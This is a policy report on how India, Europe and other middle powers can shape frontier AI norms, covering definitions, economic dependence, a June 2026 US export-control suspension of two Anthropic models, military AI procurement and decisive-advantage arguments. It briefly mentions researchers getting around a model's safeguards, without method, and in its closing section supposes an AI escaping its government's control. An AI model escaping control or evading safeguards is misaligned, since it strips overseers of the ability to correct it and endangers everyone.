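# How India, Europe and other democratic middle powers can shape the norms of frontier AI

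## Middle powers, frontier AI and what counts as influence

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them. People, businesses and armies everywhere else use these models or face rivals who do. India, Japan, the United Kingdom, the members of the European Union and others have big markets, working regulators and in a few cases factories that the AI industry cannot do without, but no company at the front of the field. Writers on AI policy call these states middle powers and disagree about what they can achieve. Some expect them to take whatever terms the United States and China offer. Others think they can use rules, supplies, money or diplomacy to change how companies build and release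 the models. Much of this disagreement depends on who counts as a middle power and what counts as success.

### The models and the norms

The broader term, general-purpose AI, comes from law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses it for models that learn from large amounts of data without human labeling, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can serve as a component in many other systems (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Frontier AI is the most capable part of that class, which the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describe as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore stop being frontier AI without changing, because someone has released a better one.

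Legislators want a fixed threshold, so they tend to define the most advanced models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, reserves the label "frontier model" for those above 10²⁶, ten times as many. Size is only a rough guide to ability, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing many details of how they train their largest models, so outsiders often have to estimate the compute.

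A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, for example that a developer should check whether a new model helps people make biological weapons before releasing it. It can rest on a voluntary commitment, a technical standard or a law. The Seoul text is a voluntary commitment that the UK government published on 21 May 2024, and the government has since added more companies to the list of signatories. ISO/IEC 42001 is a technical standard in which two international standards bodies set out how an organization should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. The AI Act is a law, and companies that break it can be fined. Lawyers call laws binding, and call most voluntary commitments and technical standards soft law. Legal force and practical effect can differ, since a company may keep a promise that no court would enforce and be slow to comply with a statute.

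### Who is a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Anton Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* uses the term for "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses the G20 without the US and China as a shorthand.

Schwab and colleagues object that a definition based on wealth excludes countries whose rules matter. Among the paper's twenty jurisdictions, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members, although Brazil would qualify anyway as a G20 member. The paper defines a middle power by its position in the AI economy. A middle power hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage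 over how others deploy the models and what developers must demonstrate. A jurisdiction meets the first condition if no developer headquartered there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates.

A later definition of Leicht's, from February 2026, comes close to this one. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which also appears on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes middle powers as nations with "significant institutional and industrial capacity but without frontier AI development capability". Both sides now start from the absence of a frontier AI developer. They still differ on what a state must have instead, and four awkward cases show how much this difference matters.

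India is the easiest of them to classify. Economists seldom class it as an advanced economy (the International Monetary Fund puts it among the emerging ones), but Leicht lists it with Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, presumably because of its size. India clearly fits the Schwab definition because it is a very large market that hosts no frontier developer.

Taiwan falls outside the G20 shorthand. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and Leicht gives Taiwan and the Netherlands as the obvious examples of economies that control a bottleneck in the supply of computing power. Schwab and colleagues include Taiwan because it enacts and enforces its own AI rules, and they use the word "jurisdiction" to avoid taking a position on its political status. Those rules are probably the less important reason to include it, since any influence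 Taiwan has over American developers is more likely to come from its chip plants than from its guidelines on AI risk.

France has Mistral, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada, home of Cohere, as boundary cases. They count both as middle powers because the two companies' models fall below 10²⁶ operations of estimated training compute. One large training run could therefore reclassify France on paper, but it would not be enough to make Mistral a frontier developer in the Seoul sense, which depends on what a model can do. Having a national champion is also not the same as being independent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points to Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

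The United Kingdom is harder to classify than either boundary case. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, began in London in 2010 and, according to Fortune (2025), still has its headquarters there. Google bought it in 2014. Read literally, a test based on where a developer has its headquarters might disqualify Britain, which Schwab and colleagues nevertheless include in their sample. Treating Google as the developer resolves this problem. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, a cooperation agreement, names Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, as the other party, and Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google when it ranks organizations. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, makes the general point that what matters strategically is "the locus of control, not the source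 of technology".

British ministers seem to see their position in much the same way. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, spoke of reducing "over-dependencies" on foreign technology and of working with "so-called middle powers" on regulation (The National, *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, 2026). Still, having a laboratory in London may help Britain. Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind gives the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, priority technical access to its frontier models. It is hard to tell how much of that access Britain owes to the laboratory's location and how much to the institute's expertise.

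Control of the developer is therefore the better criterion, and by that criterion India, Taiwan, France, the United Kingdom and the EU as a whole are all middle powers. A country need not remain a middle power permanently. Leicht predicts in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that "Most countries will never have frontier AI", which leaves room for exceptions. South Korea wants to be one. It plans to start a frontier AI program in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, roughly $3 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. But in August 2026 the best model in the government's existing national project scored 47 on a widely used composite index, compared with 61 to 63 for three leading American models (Money Today, 2026). The project had aimed for 95% of frontier performance, which would have required a score above 57.

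### How concentrated the frontier is

According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion for China. The Chinese figure probably seriously underestimates total spending because it leaves out state-backed investment funds. No similar omission explains the middle powers' low figures.

Spending on data centers and equipment is larger still. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to lay out more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI. That now looks low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own guidance at the end of October and got $720–740 billion for four of them, without Oracle. Their third-quarter spending alone came to over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. At that rate the four companies spend the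 whole budget of South Korea's planned frontier program in under two days. (It would be a mistake to add these sums to the investment figures. One measures what investors put into AI companies, the other what large firms spend on their own facilities, some of which have little to do with AI.)

Counts of models show a similar pattern, though South Korea ranks surprisingly high. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 59 "notable" models in 2025, China with 35, South Korea with eight, Europe with two (one French and one British) and Canada with one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 45 of the 102 models on the list.

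"Notable" is a looser term than "frontier". The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, based on whether they advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are heavily cited. These choices are open to dispute. When the index first appeared in April 2026, it listed 50 American, 30 Chinese and five Korean models. South Korea's science ministry asked for a check, and the Korean count rose to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Both sets of figures are still in circulation. Eight notable models are an achievement for a country of Korea's size, but the index scores suggest that none of them was at the frontier, and the single French entry surely wasn't either.

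Companies control most of the money in AI, and with it most of the day-to-day decisions. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* chapter (2026), or about a fourteenth of what private investors put into AI in 2025 alone. But the US government can overrule the companies. In June 2026, it used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user until the government lifted the controls. A middle power that wants a model handled differently can therefore try to influence the developer or the government with authority over it.

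### A test of influence

In the rest of this report, a middle power has influence when something it does causes a developer or a superpower to act differently than it otherwise would have. The June directive had an unmistakable effect of this kind, but it came from a superpower's government.

Many sensible policies fail this demanding test. A country can build a public supercomputer, or regulate how its hospitals use chatbots, without changing what any frontier developer does. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht thinks that governing deployment at home is the tractable task for middle powers and that attempts to constrain frontier development have become counterproductive. He may be right about where their effort is most useful, but that would be a reason to expect little influence, not to widen the definition to include domestic rules. He does see some room to influence the superpowers,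 because a great power's AI strategy suffers if it drives important partners toward its rival, so it should consider how they are likely to react. This mechanism is plausible, but it passes the test only when Washington or Beijing drops or changes a plan for that reason.

Influence also comes in different depths:

- Declarations: what developers and governments say and sign.
- Testing and disclosure: what a developer checks before release, which outsiders it lets examine the model, and what it publishes.
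- Training and release: whether a developer trains a given model at all, and whether and when it lets people use it.

A government can persuade AI developers to make commitments without changing what they do. At the Bletchley summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Nearly six months after the summit, Britain had apparently changed the conduct of only one of them.

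A promise about important decisions does not necessarily change them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reprints the Seoul text, in which the signatories undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. This promise covers training and release, the most consequential decisions a developer makes. But the companies have a large part in defining the thresholds, and until one of them delays, alters or abandons a model because of the clause, the influence extends only to what the companies have declared.

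The difficult part of the test is showing causation. Developers have their own reasons to test their models, including lawsuits, large customers and the wishes of their home government, and a company may let a foreign minister take credit for a safety report it would have published anyway. The evidence of influence is stronger if the change arrives with the rule and applies only where the rule does, if the company gives the rule as its reason, or if the practice lapses once the pressure ends. Brookings asserts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. This is plausible, but the claim is too general to count for much without a named company and a named change.

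A developer may respond to a country's demands by keeping its model out of that country. This technically counts as influence, because the demands changed the developer's decision about release. But the model itself is unchanged, people elsewhere can still use it, and the main effect is on the people whose government made the demands.

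## Economic stakes: growth, jobs and access to foreign models

The harm a country would suffer from losing access to a foreign model depends on how its firms and public offices use the model and what alternatives they have. A government that wants to make demands on a developer has to estimate this harm first, because it limits how much the government can demand.

### What a country gains and loses

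A country does not need to build AI models to benefit from them. A French hospital that drafts its discharge letters with an American model saves staff time for the price of a subscription. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects similar gains across the economy, with lower costs for firms, faster research and better public services. The research group Forethought argues that AI creates value together with other inputs, such as factories and staff who know the customers. Most of those inputs are outside the United States, so most of the added value should arise there too.

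This argument is convincing about where the value arises, but less so about who keeps it. Leicht and Ball expect revenue to shift from wages to returns on capital, and from the countries that use AI to the countries that build it. Both shifts would affect an economy that sells skilled labor abroad, and India's is the largest obvious example.

In a report quoted by Business Today (2026), the brokerage ICICI Securities estimates the IT services market, presumably India's, at $280–300 billion. It thinks automation could reduce revenue from traditional services by 2–3% a year over the next couple of years, or roughly $6–9 billion a year if all the revenue were traditional. It also expects a $300–400 billion market for AI-led services by 2030, though this is the total that all sellers could compete for, not a forecast of Indian firms' revenue. Indian firms are already adapting to AI. Tata Consultancy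 Services, the largest of them, announced on 11 June 2026 that it would train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's Claude models.

To illustrate where the money goes, using invented numbers, suppose an Indian IT services exporter earns $100 million a year from foreign clients. It replaces a third of its payroll with an American AI model that costs $8 million a year. All its shareholders are Indian, and for now the people it lets go find no other work.

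| $ million a year | Before | With the model, old prices | With the model, prices 15% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from foreign clients | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Wages in India | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Other costs in India | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fees to the American developer | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Profit | 20 | 32 | 17 |
| Income that stays in India | 100 | 92 | 77 |
| Tax (15% of wages, 25% of profit) | 14 | 14 | 10.25 |

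If the exporter can keep its old prices, India as a whole loses only the $8 million in fees. Workers lose $20 million and shareholders gain $12 million, and at these tax rates the government collects as much as before. But clients will probably ask for a share of the savings. If prices fall by 15%, India's income from the business falls by 23% and tax revenue by 27%.

The missing $15 million goes to the clients. If one of them is a German insurer, Germany gains, even without building a model, from the same change that costs India money. So middle powers don't all have the same economic interest in AI, because importers of office work gain more easily than exporters.

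India could still gain overall. At the lower prices, the exporter would have to sell about 30% more work to bring India's income back to $100 million. Its payroll would then be about $52 million, still below the original $60 million. Cheaper software might well create that much extra demand, and some of the workers the exporter let go would find other jobs. Much of the disagreement about the future of Indian IT is about whether this growth will come soon enough.

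The table leaves out bargaining power. Once the exporter has let a third of its staff go, the developer could raise its fee from $8 million to nearly $20 million before hiring people again became cheaper. Leicht ranks such price gouging as the mildest of three risks for countries that import AI. A worse one is rationing. Computing power is scarce, nobody can stockpile AI services, and a supplier may prefer to serve its home market or train its next model. The worst is a complete cutoff by the country that supplies the AI. Leicht calls this a "nuclear option", since it would do lasting damage to the supplying country's credibility and its companies.

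### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the United States cut off access for less than three weeks. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for vetted partners. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries around the start of June. The Wire noted press reports that India was one of them.

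On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive work, while the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

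The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Axios' *Scoop* reports that the letter required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with penalties for non-compliance. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, because US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export". Until then, export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used them against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Ten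 days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced AI, which deliberately avoided licensing.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night and protested that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that by this standard no developer could release anything. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said instead that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls reluctantly after the company refused. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company that thinks a flaw is trivial is likely to refuse to withdraw a product over it.

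On 26 June the US government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and fix them without being asked, to contribute to standards for later models and to tell the government when it sees malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised American evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their tests. It had already trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The stricter filter applied to all users, including programmers in Bengaluru and Munich. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests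 (Fortune, 2026).

Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the administration also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later dropped that restriction too.

The direct economic damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Analysts told Business Today that Indian IT firms would see little immediate disruption, because most of their AI projects were still pilots and most large firms worked with several developers. The longer-term worry was that multinational clients might hesitate to build on a model they could not run in all their offices.

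### How India and Europe reacted

On 25 June, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, sought US assurances that India's access to advanced AI would not be cut off abruptly. He did so around the time of a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains. According to headlines in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), a collection of press coverage with AI-generated summaries, Indian officials said afterwards that they had received such assurances. The US government spoke of access for trusted partners.

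India probably didn't change what Washington did. Five days later the controls ended for users in every country, on terms the Commerce Department had settled with Anthropic. Published accounts don't link this to the Indian talks, though a complaint from a large partner may have made the controls less attractive. The assurance is a declaration, and it will count as influence only if it leads a future administration to spare India from a cut-off.

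In India, the shutdown strengthened the case for sovereign AI, meaning national control over some of the models, chips, data or data centers that a country relies on. The government began planning domestically controlled infrastructure (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). There were also proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models (Stan, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, 2026). French President Macron said France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor, *National Security vs AI Access*, 2026).

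European politicians mostly talked about the risk of being cut off from AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, who is running for president of France, called the episode a "wake-up call". In Britain, Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticized the government's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

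Tugendhat's complaint suggests how a fear of losing access could weaken safety rules. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute on a workshop held with Carnegie five days after the order, observes that the world's reaction centered on an American "kill switch". The dangerous capabilities that had supposedly prompted the order got much less attention. Governments worried about losing access will use their bargaining power to keep it, and will have less left for asking developers to test or release models differently.

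### The frontier premium and four possible futures

How much a country would lose if it were cut off from foreign AI models depends on its next best option. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium".

Suppose the Indian exporter could instead use a free, downloadable model that costs $3 million a year to run but makes more mistakes, so the firm must keep $9 million worth of the staff it would otherwise have replaced. This option costs $12 million a year, against $8 million for the American model, so the premium is worth $4 million a year to the firm. The firm would lose that amount, plus the cost of switching, if Washington cut it off. The developer could also raise its fee by up to that amount before the firm left. Without the free model, the firm would have to hire people again for $20 million, and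 both the loss and the maximum fee increase would be $12 million.

The article's other variable, the speed of progress, is at least as hard to predict. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with scale, which could bring AI superior to humans in every field within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this.

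Fast or slow progress, combined with a large or small premium, gives four possible worlds. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, partly because they have learned to stop distillation (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers). The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies press for tight limits on who may use the best models. Allied governments may get some access, but the public mostly doesn't. The best bet for some middle powers is to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or have some other tie, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

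The names of the other three worlds suggest both the combination and the remedy:

- "Tiered Access" fits slow progress and a large premium. The best models remain scarce, but there is time to negotiate, so a country should try to secure a place in a high tier. The Stanford memo thinks a bargain of this kind, in which the United States exchanges assured access for security commitments, would work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.
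- "Transform or Die" fits fast progress and a small premium. Everyone can get powerful AI, including a country's competitors and enemies, and the states that reorganize their firms and public services fastest will do best.
- "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress and a small premium. Cheap models are good enough for most work, so skill in using them matters more than access to the newest one.

The paper acknowledges that the two variables are linked, because an approach that depends on huge amounts of computing power may produce both fast progress and a large lead. It also predicts that the world will move between the four scenarios. It generally recommends keeping options open and looking for leverage in the supply chain, which it describes as valuable in almost every future.

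The premium differs from task to task. In June, Anthropic had an interest in showing that the premium was small, and its tests found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. They also found that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Yet the company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws. A country can therefore be in two of these worlds at once, if cheap models are adequate for its call centers but it needs the best ones for cyber defense.

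### What Chinese open-weight models change

The strongest pressure on the premium comes from China, whose companies release many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, during the June shutdown, and that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

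This shows that for some commercial work the premium was already low enough that users would leave a leading American developer within weeks. But developers who use OpenRouter can switch models more easily than a bank or a ministry can, and price matters a lot to them. Anthropic's older models were also still on sale, so some of the movement must have been about cost or distrust of the supplier, not the loss of Fable 5.

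Having an open model available helps a middle power even if it never switches. The exporter in the illustration gets a better price from the American developer because the free model exists. Similarly, a government that could move its offices to an open model has less to fear from a cut-off, so it can press an American developer harder, at least where the cheaper model is good enough.

An Indian bank that stores a Chinese model on its own machines depends on China for the next version, though nobody in Beijing can remotely switch off the copy it already has. Leicht questions whether Chinese companies will keep giving their models away once other countries rely on them, and notes that open models are usually a generation behind the frontier. The bank could use an old model for years if AI progress is slow, but fast progress might leave that model of little use within months. In that case,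 a decision in China to stop publishing models would have almost the same effect as cutting off access. A customer who uses a Chinese company's own servers has no stored copy, and is as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June.

American decisions matter here too. Running an open model takes advanced chips, which were the main target of US export controls before the Fable order. If a cheap model gained some of its ability by distilling American models, its quality also depends on how well American laboratories guard those models, so the premium could widen again even if Chinese policy does not change.

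Some governments want to combine open models and varied hardware into a "third stack" independent of both superpowers. According to the Stanford memo, this is viable only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on standards for buying and using AI and pools its purchasing power. The memo also warns that Washington might see the project as a threat and offer individual members separate deals.

### Competing on adoption

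Leicht and Ball think middle powers should concentrate on using AI well. In their view, these countries have lost the race to build frontier AI but can still compete to adapt it to their governments and economies. They have an advantage over the poorest countries because they have working institutions to transform. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, argued similarly in 2024 that India should become the "use-case capital of the world" instead of building another language model.

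Leicht insists on the best models because of competition. High-frequency trading firms spend fortunes to be microseconds faster, and he expects small differences in AI to matter similarly in many more industries. Public offices face pressure too, because companies and citizens will send them AI-written filings and legal challenges faster than officials can read them without AI. He criticizes governments that protect a weaker national product, citing French civil servants who struggle with an official video-call system, then give up and use the telephone. This is a fair warning, but one bad video-call system doesn't show that a domestic language model would be as bad.

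Only 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. That figure includes firms that use only simple tools, and it doesn't measure how well firms use AI. But Europe has the industrial skills and specialized data that make AI useful in factories, and even critics of Leicht's approach agree with him about that.

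The economist Cristina Caffarra, the fiercest of those critics, argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American laboratories would lead to further capture. She rejects the premise that all value depends on frontier models, and sees the proposed inducements for American data centers (permits, energy subsidies, tax breaks) as paying to become dependent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more balanced. It treats alignment with a superpower as one of four reasonable strategies, since it is fast and spares a country the cost of developing its own technology. But Chatham House also warns that junior partners have little room for maneuver when the superpower's priorities change, and may have to adopt its standards and values.

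Forethought argues that middle powers and AI developers depend on each other. The more a middle power uses frontier AI, the more revenue a developer loses by cutting it off. Data centers abroad would also strengthen the developer's position against its own government.

The events of June support only part of this. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to restore access and worked hard to do so, but the decision was the US government's. The government went ahead even though its order deprived an American company of the use of its best product everywhere, including in the United States. India is also a smaller customer than its rank as Anthropic's second-largest market suggests, accounting for only 5.8% of the company's customers in 2025. The Stanford memo notes that even real leverage may not last, since a supplier that has been threatened once will look for ways to do without the country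 that threatened it.

Forethought also suggests that middle powers could buy shares in the developers once these companies go public, which would return some of the profits that flow abroad. But at the $965 billion valuation reported for Anthropic in August, a 1% stake would cost nearly $10 billion, or about two years of the fund proposed in India.

Leicht accepts much of the worry about dependence. He proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with several developers, covering both public offices and private firms, instead of leaving each company to buy subscriptions whose terms can change at any time. He also wants them to build software that lets users swap one model for another, spread their computing across several places, and keep a weaker model from an ally, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback. None of this would have stopped the order of 12 June, since a contract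 with Anthropic can't bind the Commerce Department.

A working fallback would have helped more. Suppose the Indian exporter spends $1 million a year keeping the free model tested and ready. If it then lost the American model for a year, it would pay $12 million for the fallback instead of $20 million for new staff. That $8 million saving justifies the yearly expense if the chance of losing access for a whole year is above one in eight. The threshold is lower if rehiring takes months while clients wait. A finance director who thinks the June order will not be repeated will probably not spend the money. A government has more reason to, because the same order would hit all the country's exporters at once, and because a state that can manage without a model for a while can bargain harder with the company that sells it.

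## Military and security stakes, and rules for AI in war

India and the European states have security interests in the best AI models that sometimes conflict with their wish to restrain the companies and governments that control them. A company that loses access to a good model can roughly estimate the cost, but a defense ministry finds this harder because the damage depends on what capabilities its enemies have in the meantime.

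### Early access to models that find software flaws

A model that quickly finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, which is why Anthropic reserved its Mythos models for vetted partners. A country whose institutions are among those partners has a head start in fixing flaws until attackers have a comparable model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country's banks, power companies and ministries run software with 600 serious flaws that a new model can find. Their engineers can fix 100 a month, and attackers will have a similar model in six months. If the country gets access on the first day, it can use the six-month head start to fix everything. If it gets access three months late, 300 flaws will remain when attackers get their model. The same number will remain if it gets access on the first day but its engineers can fix only 50 a month. Hiring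 engineers can therefore help as much as negotiating for early access.

The loss is smaller for software that the whole world uses. If an American company with early access fixes its operating system, users in Pune and Turin get the update too. The danger is greater in programs that only one country uses, such as a national payment network or a tax office's records system, because no foreign company has much reason to check them. The government could check them itself with an American model, but if the model runs on American servers, the government has to send its most sensitive code there, which some security officials will surely refuse to do.

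Access can also end abruptly. During the June 2026 cut-off, some American organizations got Mythos 5 back four days before anyone abroad did. A government planning for a crisis has to consider who would get priority in a longer cut-off.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) finds that middle powers are anxious about their cyber security, and concludes from earlier crises that they are stronger together. Pooling knowledge of security flaws would help most with equipment they share. If German engineers find a flaw in a factory controller that Indian plants also use, one warning protects both countries. But intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it for spying, and they would have to disclose some of these flaws for pooling to work.

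### What India and Europe buy

In March 2025, NATO bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, for its military headquarters. Maven combines satellite images, sensor readings and reports into one picture and marks possible targets on it. According to NATO, the system includes large language models. In its defense review of June 2025, the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons. Three months later it announced a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years.

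Germany buys some of its AI weapons at home. In February 2026, its parliament's budget committee approved first orders, worth about €540 million, for attack drones from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. The German military gets its cloud software from Google, but the military's IT company runs the system in its own data centers, cut off from Google's network.

France has probably gone furthest in trying to do without American suppliers. Its defense ministry set up an AI agency in 2024 with a budget of about €300 million a year, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets the armed forces use Mistral's models. But the agency's classified supercomputer comes from a partnership between the French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

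India's defense ministry created an AI project agency in 2019 and earmarked only about ₹1 billion a year (roughly $10 million) for AI projects, compared with a total ministry budget of about ₹7.85 trillion for 2026–27. The earmark understates India's spending on military AI, since most of the country's military AI comes inside larger purchases. Akashteer, a network built by the state-owned company Bharat Electronics, merges data from many radars so that air-defense units can react faster, and the army used it in the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. In the same conflict, India reportedly used Israeli-designed drones that circle over an area until they find a target. It has also ordered 31 large surveillance and strike drones from the American company General Atomics, in a 2024 deal worth about $3.5 billion.

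India relies less on any single arms supplier than Europe does. European members of NATO got 64% of their imported arms from the United States in 2020–24, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. India's largest suppliers over the same period were Russia (36%) and France (33%). These figures cover all major weapons, so they are only a rough guide to dependence in AI, where Russia has little to offer and American companies supply most of the software and design most of the chips.

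Dependence on AI also differs from dependence on arms because a supplier can cut off access to a model on its servers within hours. A missile keeps working without its maker's support, at least until it needs spare parts. Running the model on disconnected machines, as the German military does with its cloud, removes this danger, but the buyer still needs updates and new chips.

The EU has started to put this concern into its purchasing rules. SAFE, a 2025 program of up to €150 billion in defense loans, generally limits parts from outside the EU and a few associated countries to 35% of a product's cost. For AI and some other advanced equipment, the contractor must also be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. These rules might move some orders from American to European companies. They cover who controls the product, but do not require more thorough testing of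 the AI or human approval of its decisions.

### Could one state gain a decisive advantage?

Some writers worry that one state could use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Forethought thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. As an example of what could follow, it describes the United States producing 99% of world output. America's allies would then keep their independence only as long as Washington wanted them to.

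The argument needs five premises:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so the state with the best AI also improves it fastest.
2. Other states can't catch up by copying, stealing or buying the technology.
3. The leader can turn its better AI into military superiority before the others adapt.
4. Nobody stops the leader first, by agreement or by force.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

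The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose one country is always six months ahead of another. If AI capability (on some suitable scale) doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable, even though the follower hasn't slowed down. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, the gap doesn't widen this way, and the outcome depends on much more than who has the best model.

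The second and third premises are also open to doubt. Chinese companies already give away models that are good enough for much commercial work, and a state doesn't need the best AI to defend itself well. A better drone design is useless without factories, metals and months of testing. The leader may not be American, either. Forethought thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China would reach superintelligence first, or win the industrial race that followed.

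Nuclear weapons are the strongest obstacle. Forethought advises middle powers to maintain a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so that they keep some bargaining power. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but Germany and Japan would have to rely on another country's. This protection would fail if a superintelligence could locate submarines or intercept missiles, and nobody knows whether it could.

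Middle powers are still at risk if the fourth premise is false. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack the leader's data centers while it still can, and American allies could be drawn into a war between superpowers. The same is true if the fifth premise is false, because an AI that escapes its own government's control would endanger everyone.

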